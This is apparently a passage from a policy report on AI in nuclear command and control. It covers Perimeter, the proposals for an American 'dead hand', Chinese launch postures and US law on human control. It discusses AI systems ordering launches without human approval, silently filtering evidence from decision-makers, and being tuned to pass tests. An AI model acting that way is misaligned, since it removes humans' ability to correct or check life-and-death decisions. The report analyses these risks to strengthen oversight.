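An attack on those systems would threaten a country's ability to retaliate more than it would risk an unauthorised launch. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that if a country's command system is vulnerable, its second-strike capability is less secure than much of the literature assumes. To keep orders from reaching the surviving submarines, an attacker would have to block every route the United States uses to send those orders. But Hays warns that the new digital equipment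 needs protection throughout its supply chain, a problem that the older analogue equipment either didn't have or had in a different form. If several routes shared a compromised component, having multiple routes would provide less protection than it seemed to.

Even an intrusion that failed to take over a warning system could be dangerous during a crisis. Pimpale thinks a takeover is unlikely, but that an attacker could use AI that finds software flaws to confuse the system or make officers trust it less. Officers might then discount a correct reading that no missiles were coming. Such readings ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so losing confidence in them would remove an important protection against accidental war.

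### A hypothetical crisis over Taiwan

The following crisis is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. China has blockaded Taiwan, and American and Chinese forces are fighting with conventional weapons.

On the third day, American aircraft attack DF-26 launchers that threaten US ships, along with the launchers' command post. The Americans do not know that some of the launchers carry nuclear missiles. China disables several American infrared satellites because they have been warning the ships of missile attacks. Both governments have acted for conventional reasons, but each now has some evidence that the other is preparing for nuclear war. In Washington, advisers raise their estimate of the chance of a Chinese nuclear attack from almost zero to 5 per cent.

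Meanwhile, an American program combines drone video, radar images and intercepted signals, and reports that it is tracking 90 per cent of China's mobile ICBM launchers. Chinese commanders do not know this figure, but they notice that American drones keep appearing near launchers they thought were well hidden. They move the rest into tunnels and send missile submarines to sea. Kroenig and Massa would expect sensible precautions like these. But the American program has learned to associate such movements with preparations for a nuclear attack, and it flags them as a threat.

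China then adopts a launch-under-attack policy for the rest of the crisis. American intelligence detects the change, and officers in Washington worry that China could now launch its missiles before American ones reached them. They plan shorter conferences and ask the President to be ready to decide on satellite data alone, without waiting for radar.

On the fifth day, the damaged satellite network reports missiles leaving China. Suppose it still detects 99 per cent of attacks, but with fewer satellites it now gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the estimated probability of an attack rises from 5 per cent to 84 per cent, so about one such alarm in six would be false. A President who believed that most Chinese weapons would survive might have a threshold of 90 per cent, as in the left-hand column of the table, and would wait. One who trusted the tracking program might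 have a threshold of 60 per cent and would launch, even though the program had missed a tenth of the launchers and all of the submarines.

The alarm in this example is false, and the President could find that out by waiting about ten minutes for the radars, which would detect nothing. Earlier, American planners could have left the DF-26 command post alone and accepted a greater danger to their ships, and China could have jammed the satellites temporarily instead of disabling them. Either government could have told the other what it was trying to do, although the other might not have believed it.

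Kroenig and Massa would say that real leaders would take one of these opportunities, and they may well be right. Every step has to go wrong for the crisis to end in nuclear war, so the whole sequence is probably unlikely. But the steps are not independent. The attack on the satellites raises suspicion and makes false alarms more common, and the tracking program frightens China and gives the President too much confidence. Treating each danger as a separate small risk would therefore underestimate the total risk.

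### Does competition push states to adopt AI too early?

A government that expects its rival to gain an advantage from AI may use software before it is ready. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough about a program to deploy it while it still has serious safety problems. Engineers might fix those problems before deployment if the technology improved very quickly, and the military would probably decide it was not ready if progress were slow.

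Horowitz describes three stages in how people learn to use a new technology. At first they trust it too much. Then, perhaps after an accident, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. Too little trust can also do harm. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loaders, which probably hurt their army's performance. In nuclear warning, officers who distrusted a good program might miss its evidence that an alarm was false. But a little too much distrust may be useful when the alternative is believing a false warning.

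Nuclear organisations will probably be slow to adopt AI. Their commanders want weapons that work and that they can control, and AI is hard to test, which is already a major obstacle to its use in the American military. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the speed of AI research matters less than how fast militaries can absorb it by changing their training, doctrine and routines. The history of American modernisation supports this. Officers are still working out how to certify the newer warning satellites, and the Pentagon is mostly focused on non-nuclear uses of AI.

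AI might also help calm a crisis. Better analysis could show that debris had damaged a satellite, or that an enemy's launchers were only taking part in an exercise. These benefits are as plausible as many of the dangers, and there is about as little evidence for them.

Nuclear organisations change slowly, which protects the parts of the system they control. This does much less to limit the use of AI in conventional intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, where the United States already used it on a large scale in the war with Iran. These activities could threaten another country's satellites, launchers or command networks. A government could therefore keep AI out of its own nuclear command system and still give a rival new reasons to fear for its nuclear forces.

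The rival may respond by taking more risks with AI. Horowitz expects countries that feel vulnerable to be more tempted by automation than countries that are confident in their second-strike capability. He adds that authoritarian governments may also want automation so that they can depend less on soldiers whose loyalty they doubt. If he is right, American efforts to track mobile missiles and build stronger defences could encourage Russia and China to automate more of their nuclear forces, whatever the United States does with its own.

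## Have Russia and China automated any part of their nuclear forces?

The Soviet Union fits Horowitz's prediction that vulnerable countries will be tempted by automation. In the early 1980s, its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave any orders. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", so that surviving missiles could still launch. It automated much of the retaliation process, but the best evidence suggests that people kept the final decision. The evidence on China is mostly about faster warning and does not show that China has automated a launch decision.

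### How Perimeter worked

The most careful technical account is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's 2001 book on Russian strategic forces. It gives three conditions for Russia to retaliate without a new order from its leader. Equipment must confirm that contact with the leader has been lost. Sensors that pick up seismic shocks and other effects must detect nuclear explosions on Russian territory. And the leader must have authorised such retaliation beforehand, probably when putting the forces on full alert. Officers at the central or a reserve command centre could then order a launch with their own codes.

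Perimeter was designed to send that order to the missiles. Command rockets would fly over the missile fields, broadcasting the order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could launch without any action by their crews.

Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build Perimeter. In this account, a senior official would switch the system on during a crisis, and it would look for signs of nuclear explosions. If it found them, it would check for a working link to the General Staff, the top military command. If the link worked and there were no further signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would shut down. If the link was dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, possibly a junior officer.

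The designers had originally planned a version that would launch the command rockets automatically if the leader activated the system and then sent no order to stop it within a set time. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the Soviet Union apparently never deployed that version because of the danger that nobody could stop it. Yarynich also said that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs.

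Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russian designers and operators and described a more automatic system:

| Step | Podvig's book and Yarynich | Blair |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the system on | The leader or another senior official | The General Staff |
| Detecting explosions and lost contact | Sensors and communications equipment | Sensors and communications equipment |
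| Deciding to launch | Officers in a command centre or bunker | Equipment produces the order, and a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" |
| Sending the order | Command rockets | Command rockets |
| Launching the missiles | Missiles in silos can launch without their crews | Missiles in silos and on trucks launch without their crews |

Blair's best evidence was a test on November 13, 1984. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket in southern Russia. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart. The test is strong evidence that the relay worked, but it shows little about who would have decided to launch in a war, because the General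 Staff had started the exercise.

Blair's small team may be the same people as Yarynich's officers in the bunker, but the two accounts differ on whether those officers had a real choice. Yarynich insisted that they "can" launch but do not have to, and when Thompson asked what he would have done, he said he could not tell. An officer with dead phone lines, sensors indicating explosions and a checklist to follow would have had little reason to refuse, so having a human in the loop was probably not much of a safeguard against faulty sensors.

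The United States relied more on people to solve the same problem. It had command rockets and explosion sensors but never joined them into one system, and for three decades a crew that could order retaliation was always in the air. Blair adds that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions.

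### A machine for waiting

Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosions. A leader with an ambiguous warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leadership died. Explosions at home are also much easier to confirm than distant launches.

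This explanation comes from people with reason to defend the system, but it would account for why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret even though a secret system could not deter the United States. Yarynich later called the secrecy "utter stupidity" because it ruled out deterrence, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

Soviet duty officers normally had to confirm a satellite warning. But according to the chapter in Podvig's book, if the number of apparent missiles passed a certain minimum, the signal might go to the highest levels automatically. The largest false alarms could therefore have received the least checking. That rule is dangerous because false alarms can be large. In November 1979 and June 1980, American displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles that did not exist.

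The Soviet Union also had an early form of computerised decision support. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

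One automatic rule restricted Soviet launches. Unlike an American President, the Soviet leader could not issue a launch order until the warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to tell the central command post to create the signal manually.

### What is known of Perimeter today

Viktor Yesin, a retired general who helped run Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has made the strongest claim that Perimeter still works. In an interview, apparently in November 2018, he said that it "is functioning, and it is even improved", according to a translation in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. He did not mention the sensors or explain who would decide to launch. The same blog translated an article by a retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, who wrote that Russia had taken the system off duty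 in June 1995. Timoshenko also believed that Perimeter could make decisions by itself.

Both men had left the service, and neither produced documents. The closest thing to an official statement came in November 2020, when Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", according to a Kremlin summary reported by The Moscow Times (2020). This is good evidence of general modernisation, but not of any particular change to Perimeter.

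Russia probably still has some version of the system as a backup channel, as Podvig's book described it in 2001. Yesin's word "improved" could mean anything from new radios to new software. None of these accounts mentions machine learning, and the system that Yarynich described needed only simple rules.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Two of the weapons that Putin unveiled in 2018 would travel for a long time without a crew. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In October 2025 Russia announced that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. At 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take more than two days to cross 5,000 kilometres of ocean.

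Russia's Poseidon torpedo would have to navigate and perhaps avoid defenders by itself. An ICBM also guides itself and cannot be recalled, but its flight lasts about half an hour. A war could end while Poseidon was still on its way, and radio signals travel so poorly through seawater that Russia might have trouble sending it an order to stop.

Russia's Poseidon does not require software that decides whether to start a nuclear attack. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) describes it as a weapon that people launch at a coastal target and that explodes on arrival. A Poseidon left waiting at sea with instructions to attack after losing contact with Moscow would be far more worrying, but the weapon's long range is not evidence that Russia plans to use it this way.

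### China's move towards faster launch

China is building the equipment it would need to launch under attack. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon said that China's infrared satellites could reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert could reach a command centre within three to four minutes. China also has large ground-based warning radars. Putin announced in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system.

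China's intentions are harder to establish than its equipment. The Pentagon believes China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch under attack. Chinese military writing supports this estimate. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Science, said that China could launch once it had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way. But the textbook is not a statement of China's war plans, and China might, as Acton suggested, adopt such a posture only during a crisis. Launching under attack would be compatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, provided that the warning was correct.

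This posture would put Chinese leaders under much the same time pressure as an American President. If a missile from a nearby submarine took 15 minutes to arrive and the alert took four, they would have 11 minutes at most to check the warning, decide and get their own missiles out of the silos. That would give them a reason to automate some of the checking and communication, even if they never let a computer order a launch.

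Evidence about AI in Chinese command is weaker still, because it comes mainly from journals and general policy documents. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese military thinkers who took AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go as a sign that AI could help commanders make decisions. They were writing mostly about conventional war, and officers who publish ambitious ideas may have no influence on what the military buys. On nuclear weapons, China officially agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control, which Scharre and Depp call "a valuable first step".

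### The case for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that the United States should consider automating retaliation. They believe new Russian and Chinese weapons leave a President too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection and destroy parts of the command system first.

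Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies. The United States could put ICBMs on trucks and trains so that more would survive a surprise attack. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders had as little time to react as American leaders do and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in all three and offer AI as a fourth option. They also warn that AI is "no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program can learn Go.

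*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up Lowther and McGiffin's earlier proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) sets out a more specific version. Soon after taking office, a President would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would analyse warning data and show the President which of these choices best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the President could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the enemy. It would then match an incoming attack to the closest scenario and order the chosen response without further approval.

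Lowther and McGiffin say this would not give AI decision-making authority, because the President would have made the decisions in advance. But no real attack would match a scenario exactly. Software would still have to determine whether the attack was real, how large it was and which prepared response was the closest fit. Those are the hardest judgements a President would face.

The proposal is also more dangerous than Perimeter because the American system could respond to a warning, whereas Perimeter waited for explosions. A false alarm could start a war. Lowther and McGiffin would require several differently designed algorithms to agree before passing on an assessment, and would bring in a person if the algorithms disagreed. They compare this with dual phenomenology. But algorithms given the same false data, such as the simulated attack of November 1979, could all make the same mistake.

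O'Brien disputes the claim that warning time is disappearing. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ICBM on a long route, so leaders have more time to move or give orders, although it's harder to predict where it will land. The Poseidon torpedo cannot reach the STRATCOM headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a danger, but have been since the Cold War.

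O'Brien also doubts that an automated system could cope with the data it would receive in a war. A Go program always has the exact position of every stone, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would send false signals and attack the satellites and networks that supplied the system. He does want AI to help analysts connect pieces of intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and others of it later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis.

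An automated system might even make an attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which many players who found a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system exploited it. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack.

O'Brien proposes more mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, all of which are cheaper and much less risky than an automatic system. A President could also leave sealed instructions aboard submarines, as British prime ministers do. These measures make retaliation more certain without making it faster. Lowther and McGiffin are right that Presidents get too little practice for the decision to retaliate, but a President could rehearse it without an automatic system.

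### Why giving up a choice can make a threat believable

Automation could also make a country's nuclear threats more believable. If carrying out a threat would bring a devastating reply, the other side may assume the leader is bluffing. The standard comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the ability to back down.

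Suppose the threatened country would lose *C* by giving in and *L* in a nuclear strike, and that *r* is the chance of a strike if it refuses. Giving in is better if *r* × *L* > *C*, or *r* > *C*/*L*. If *C* is 5 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 5 per cent, so a threat that a human leader would carry out only 2 per cent of the time would fail.

Now suppose the leader announces an automatic system that would launch 90 per cent of the time. The threatened country thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the system is switched on. It therefore puts the chance of a strike at 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 2%, or 10.8 per cent, and giving in becomes the better choice. A doubtful claim can work if the possible loss is large enough.

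Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of a malfunction could make a country more willing to back down, but that depends on whether backing down removes the danger. If 7 of the 10.8 percentage points of risk came from accidents that could happen even if the country backed down, giving in would reduce the risk by only 3.8 points, less than the 5 needed to make it worthwhile. An unreliable machine is therefore useful for coercion only if its owner can convince others that it will be switched off once they comply. The owner also risks the machine starting a war by mistake.

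### The British experiment

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automated threats are more persuasive. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian warning systems detected NATO's attack, and British and American intelligence confirmed that the AI system was on.

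The first study had 800 members of the British public, about 400 for each version. The second had about 1,060 and dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third had 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
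| Support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first public study, the share of respondents who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, so at least in this scenario it was less politically damaging than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

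The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Neither explanation has been tested separately. With only 117 participants, a difference of nine percentage points amounts to about ten people.

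The 2025 version of the study also included a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs were less willing to defy an explicit threat under Putin's control than the vague one, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the explicit threat reduced their willingness by another 0.18 points. Most of the effect among MPs therefore came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without giving up any control.

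A survey can show how people react to a description of a threat, but these MPs had no intelligence briefings, no allies to consult and no lives at stake. A real prime minister would also have days of signals from Moscow to interpret, and could bargain or look for a way to disable the system. The scenario told participants that the automatic system was definitely on, which removed perhaps the largest obstacle to making the threat credible. Russia would have to prove that the system was on without revealing how an enemy could defeat it, and the system would not bind Putin if he could secretly switch it off.

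The experiment also looked only at the people receiving the threat. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a state might use automation to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter was meant for defence. The state's leader would then have to trust a machine not to start a nuclear war by accident. The Soviet high command considered taking that risk for retaliation alone and apparently decided against it, even though it had good reason to fear a surprise attack.

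## What do American law and policy require of human control?

American leaders have also decided against letting a machine order a launch, but mostly in policy documents that a President can change. Congress has endorsed the principle in law but has not yet made it an outright ban.

### Which promises are binding?

The basic commitment comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It says that people must stay in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing decisions" on whether a President starts or stops using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration repeated the rule in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security. The review directs the Defense Department, but neither document is a law, and a later President can replace either.

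In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck sought a firmer rule by introducing the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal money for any autonomous weapon that launched a nuclear weapon, or chose targets for a nuclear launch, without "meaningful human control". Neither house passed the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, though some accounts describe it as law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a launch ban only as something the four sponsors "sought". A Senate committee proposed a ban again in 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if one were already in force.

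Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It covers the working of the weapons, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a President's decision requires "positive human actions". Congress worded it as a statement of policy, so it sets an expectation for officials but does not make any particular program unlawful.

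Section 1638 is also narrower than the promise in the 2022 posture review. It concerns how people carry out a decision, while the review also covers the actions that inform one. A program that gave the President a misleading picture of an attack could comply with section 1638 as long as people carried out the order.

STRATCOM has used both a narrow and a broad version of the promise. In an October 2024 speech, General Cotton promised only that AI would not make the decisions. In his March 2025 statement to Congress, under President Trump, he returned to the broader 2022 wording. A commander's testimony only reports policy and does not bind the next commander.

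The act for fiscal year 2026 regulates the Pentagon's use of AI more generally. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises selected sections, none of which deals with nuclear launch. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI systems, covering dangers such as corrupted training data. Section 1533 creates a team to write common standards for assessing AI models.

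These general rules may miss nuclear software. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the department must assess only "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year. A planning tool for a few hundred cleared officers at STRATCOM could fall below that limit, however much harm its errors might do. The standards are not due until June 2027, and the first assessments not until January 2028.

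The same act requires a committee of senior officials to report to Congress on advanced AI, including safeguards for human decision-making, by January 31, 2027. At the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee existed.

### A different standard for missile defence

The promise about nuclear weapons does not cover the interceptors that would shoot down incoming missiles. Those come under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this does not mean manual control. A person might assess the situation and switch on a weapon that then chooses and attacks targets by itself.

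That looser standard makes sense for an interceptor that has only a few minutes to act. But some sensors serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, so software the Pentagon approved under it could influence a nuclear decision.

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need". Since the 2026 act, the department has had to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver and explain the reason. The directive covers weapons, so a program that only interprets warning data or drafts advice would not go through this review.

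### The current administration's push for speed

In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which a system might not do quite what its users intend. The memo does not cancel the nuclear promise, but its emphasis on speed is at odds with the slow testing needed to make that promise meaningful. On June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to update their buying procedures within 120 days so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies.

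The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how little a supplier's own rules can do to control military AI. In February 2026 the department gave the company an ultimatum over its limits on military use (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The Washington Post reported that one argument was over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. A defence official said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon it could call the company to work something out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to missile-defence uses.

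An officer should not have to consult a software company while a missile is in flight, so any limits on AI in nuclear command must be settled beforehand. Contracts are a poor way to set those limits, because the Pentagon can buy from another company that imposes fewer conditions. Only Congress or the President can set a rule that applies to every supplier.

### The launch ban in the 2027 defence bill

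The Senate Armed Services Committee approved such a rule on June 10, 2026, in its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced most of the surrounding text two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

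The ban is part of a wider set of rules on military AI. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in charge of lethal force. Under the Senate Armed Services Committee's text, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets. The committee says the text would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and create a central record of incidents. It also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and was not trying to slow the military's adoption of AI.

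The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which the Arms Control Association says Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Under the committee's text, AI could therefore recommend every target in a strike as long as a person decided to launch it.

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. In the Senate, a motion to open debate on the committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), had failed on July 14. Senators voted 50 to 46 in favour, but the motion needed 60 votes.

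On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text drawn from the two versions. Both houses still had to pass it, and the President had to sign it. Negotiators can change or drop any provision when merging the versions, so the committee's June vote does not show that the launch ban survived.

### What a person in the loop may not see

Suppose a warning program receives 1,000 detections, dismisses 997 as harmless and passes three to an officer, who concludes that one is an attack. A planning program then compares 60 possible responses and shows the President the four it ranks highest. The President chooses one, officers send the order and crews turn their keys.

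People have made every decision normally considered critical, but nobody has looked at the 997 dismissed detections or the 56 responses that did not appear on the screen. If the program dismissed evidence that there was no attack, or left out a response that might have ended the war, the President could not have corrected the error. Automation bias would make this worse, but the problem would exist even if everyone checked the program's output carefully, because the output would not include what the program had left out.

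The posture review does not define "critical", so it is unclear whether this arrangement keeps the 2022 promise. If dismissing a detection is critical to informing the President, a person should approve each dismissal, which would be impractical because satellite software already filters out background heat. If only the final assessment is critical, software could do almost everything before it. The government could make this clearer by publishing even a short list of steps that always require a person.

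The texts differ most in how they treat the steps before a launch:

| Text | Legal force | AI orders a launch by itself | AI chooses targets and a person orders the strike | AI filters warnings or ranks options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | Policy that a President can change | Barred | Allowed with a person at critical steps | Allowed with a person at critical steps |
| 2023 bill | Never became law | Would have lost federal funding | Would have required "meaningful human control" | Not covered |
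| Section 1638 of the 2025 act | Law, but worded as a statement of policy | Contrary to the policy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Senate committee's 2027 draft | Not law | Would be barred | Not barred | Not barred |

Lowther and McGiffin could argue that their automatic system complied even with the ban on launch decisions, because the President would have chosen the responses in advance. Congress could settle the matter by requiring a person to approve each launch after the warning arrives.

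A narrow statutory ban would outlast a change of President and would disrupt little, because the military has no plans to do what the ban would forbid. Opponents can reasonably say that this makes a statute unnecessary, and that careless wording might prohibit useful automation, such as software that reroutes messages around a damaged satellite. The main drawback of a narrow ban is that politicians might treat the problem as solved while the more likely uses of AI, in warning and advice, remained unregulated.

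### How to test whether people are in control

A promise to keep a person in the loop is hard to test, because almost any arrangement with an approval button could satisfy it. Gillibrand's Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would set more specific requirements. It would classify AI that selects nuclear targets or carries out a nuclear launch as a "high-consequence" application. The military could not use such a system until an official at least as senior as an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed in writing that it met a list of conditions.

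The safeguards include realistic testing, a record of known faults, procedures for overriding the system, and a plan for what to do if it fails. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice, along with the names or positions of the people accountable for decisions. In extraordinary circumstances, the department could notify Congress up to 48 hours after the system was in use.

The bill has a gap in the same place as the others. Its definition of high-consequence AI mentions nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, but its list of mandatory categories names only nuclear targeting and launch. The Secretary of Defense would probably have to decide separately to bring a warning classifier under the rules. Most of the bill's conditions would suit warning and planning software too. The bill has not advanced beyond its referral to committee in June.

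Independent evaluation matters because developers and commanders both have reasons to want a program to pass. A team separate from the developer already examines the Air Force's missile software for faults that could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. For AI, the evaluators would also need to choose their own test cases and keep them secret, since developers could otherwise train the program to pass those particular tests.

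The Senate committee would give much of this work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the office's deputy directors and annual reports. Better reports would help Congress but would not replace the lost testers.

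To reconstruct what happened in a false alarm, investigators would need the original sensor data, the exact version of the software, its output and confidence score, the detections and options it left out, and a record of what each person did in response. If the military stored only the final recommendation, investigators would know as little as NORAD's staff did in June 1980, when they could not see their own outgoing messages. A language model's written explanation could not replace these records, because it may not describe what produced the answer.

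Human control also requires enough time to disagree, and the military could use exercises to measure how much time officers need. Evaluators might plant 20 wrong assessments and count how many the officers reject. If, to use invented numbers, officers caught 18 when they had five minutes but only nine when they had one, human review would be a much weaker safeguard at the faster pace. Commanders could use the results of a real exercise to set a minimum time for review. They would also have to make sure that serious objections reached the President.

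Finally, the system has to work without AI. Besides direct sensor readings, officers would need strike options that planners had prepared and checked by hand. A realistic test would disconnect the AI without warning, halfway through a simulated alarm. If the staff could no longer finish their work in time, the AI would have become essential, even though its official role was only to advise. This could happen gradually if the military cut staff because the AI was reducing their workload. The Senate committee's bill would require a study of whether AI is weakening essential military skills, which could help reveal this dependence.

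### Why software that is retrained is hard to certify

Certification normally applies to one fixed version of a system. When engineers change ordinary software, they can often trace which functions the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining a neural network can change millions of internal numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "ignore sunlight on clouds". Engineers therefore cannot easily show that what they tested before still works the same way.

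A better average score does not solve this. Suppose the old version of a warning program makes ten errors in 10,000 test cases and the new version makes eight. Six of those eight errors might be on cases that the old version got right. Officers who had learned when to distrust the old program would then face faults they did not know about.

Testing for rare errors also takes an enormous number of cases. If a program has a probability *p* of making a serious error in each independent case, the chance that it makes none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below *p*, testers need enough error-free cases to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

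(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* is roughly 3 / *p*

Testers would need about 3,000 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below one in a thousand, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. Real warnings could supply far fewer than three million cases, so testers would have to rely on simulations.

Each retrained version would in principle need its own three million cases. Testers could reuse the old ones, but if developers kept adjusting the program after seeing the results, it would gradually become good at that particular test. Passing would then be weaker evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar missile.

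The simplest solution is to stop retraining the program once the military has certified it, but a frozen classifier would become less reliable as missiles and sensors changed. Commercial language models are hard to keep unchanged, because companies release new ones several times a year and eventually withdraw the old ones. A nuclear command system that used one would need a contract guaranteeing access to a fixed version, and a certification process fast enough to replace that version before it became obsolete.

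The military could also run a new version alongside the old one for several months without showing its results to the officers on duty. Evaluators would study each case where the two disagreed. This would catch many ordinary faults before officers relied on the new version, but it could not show how that version would behave in a real attack.

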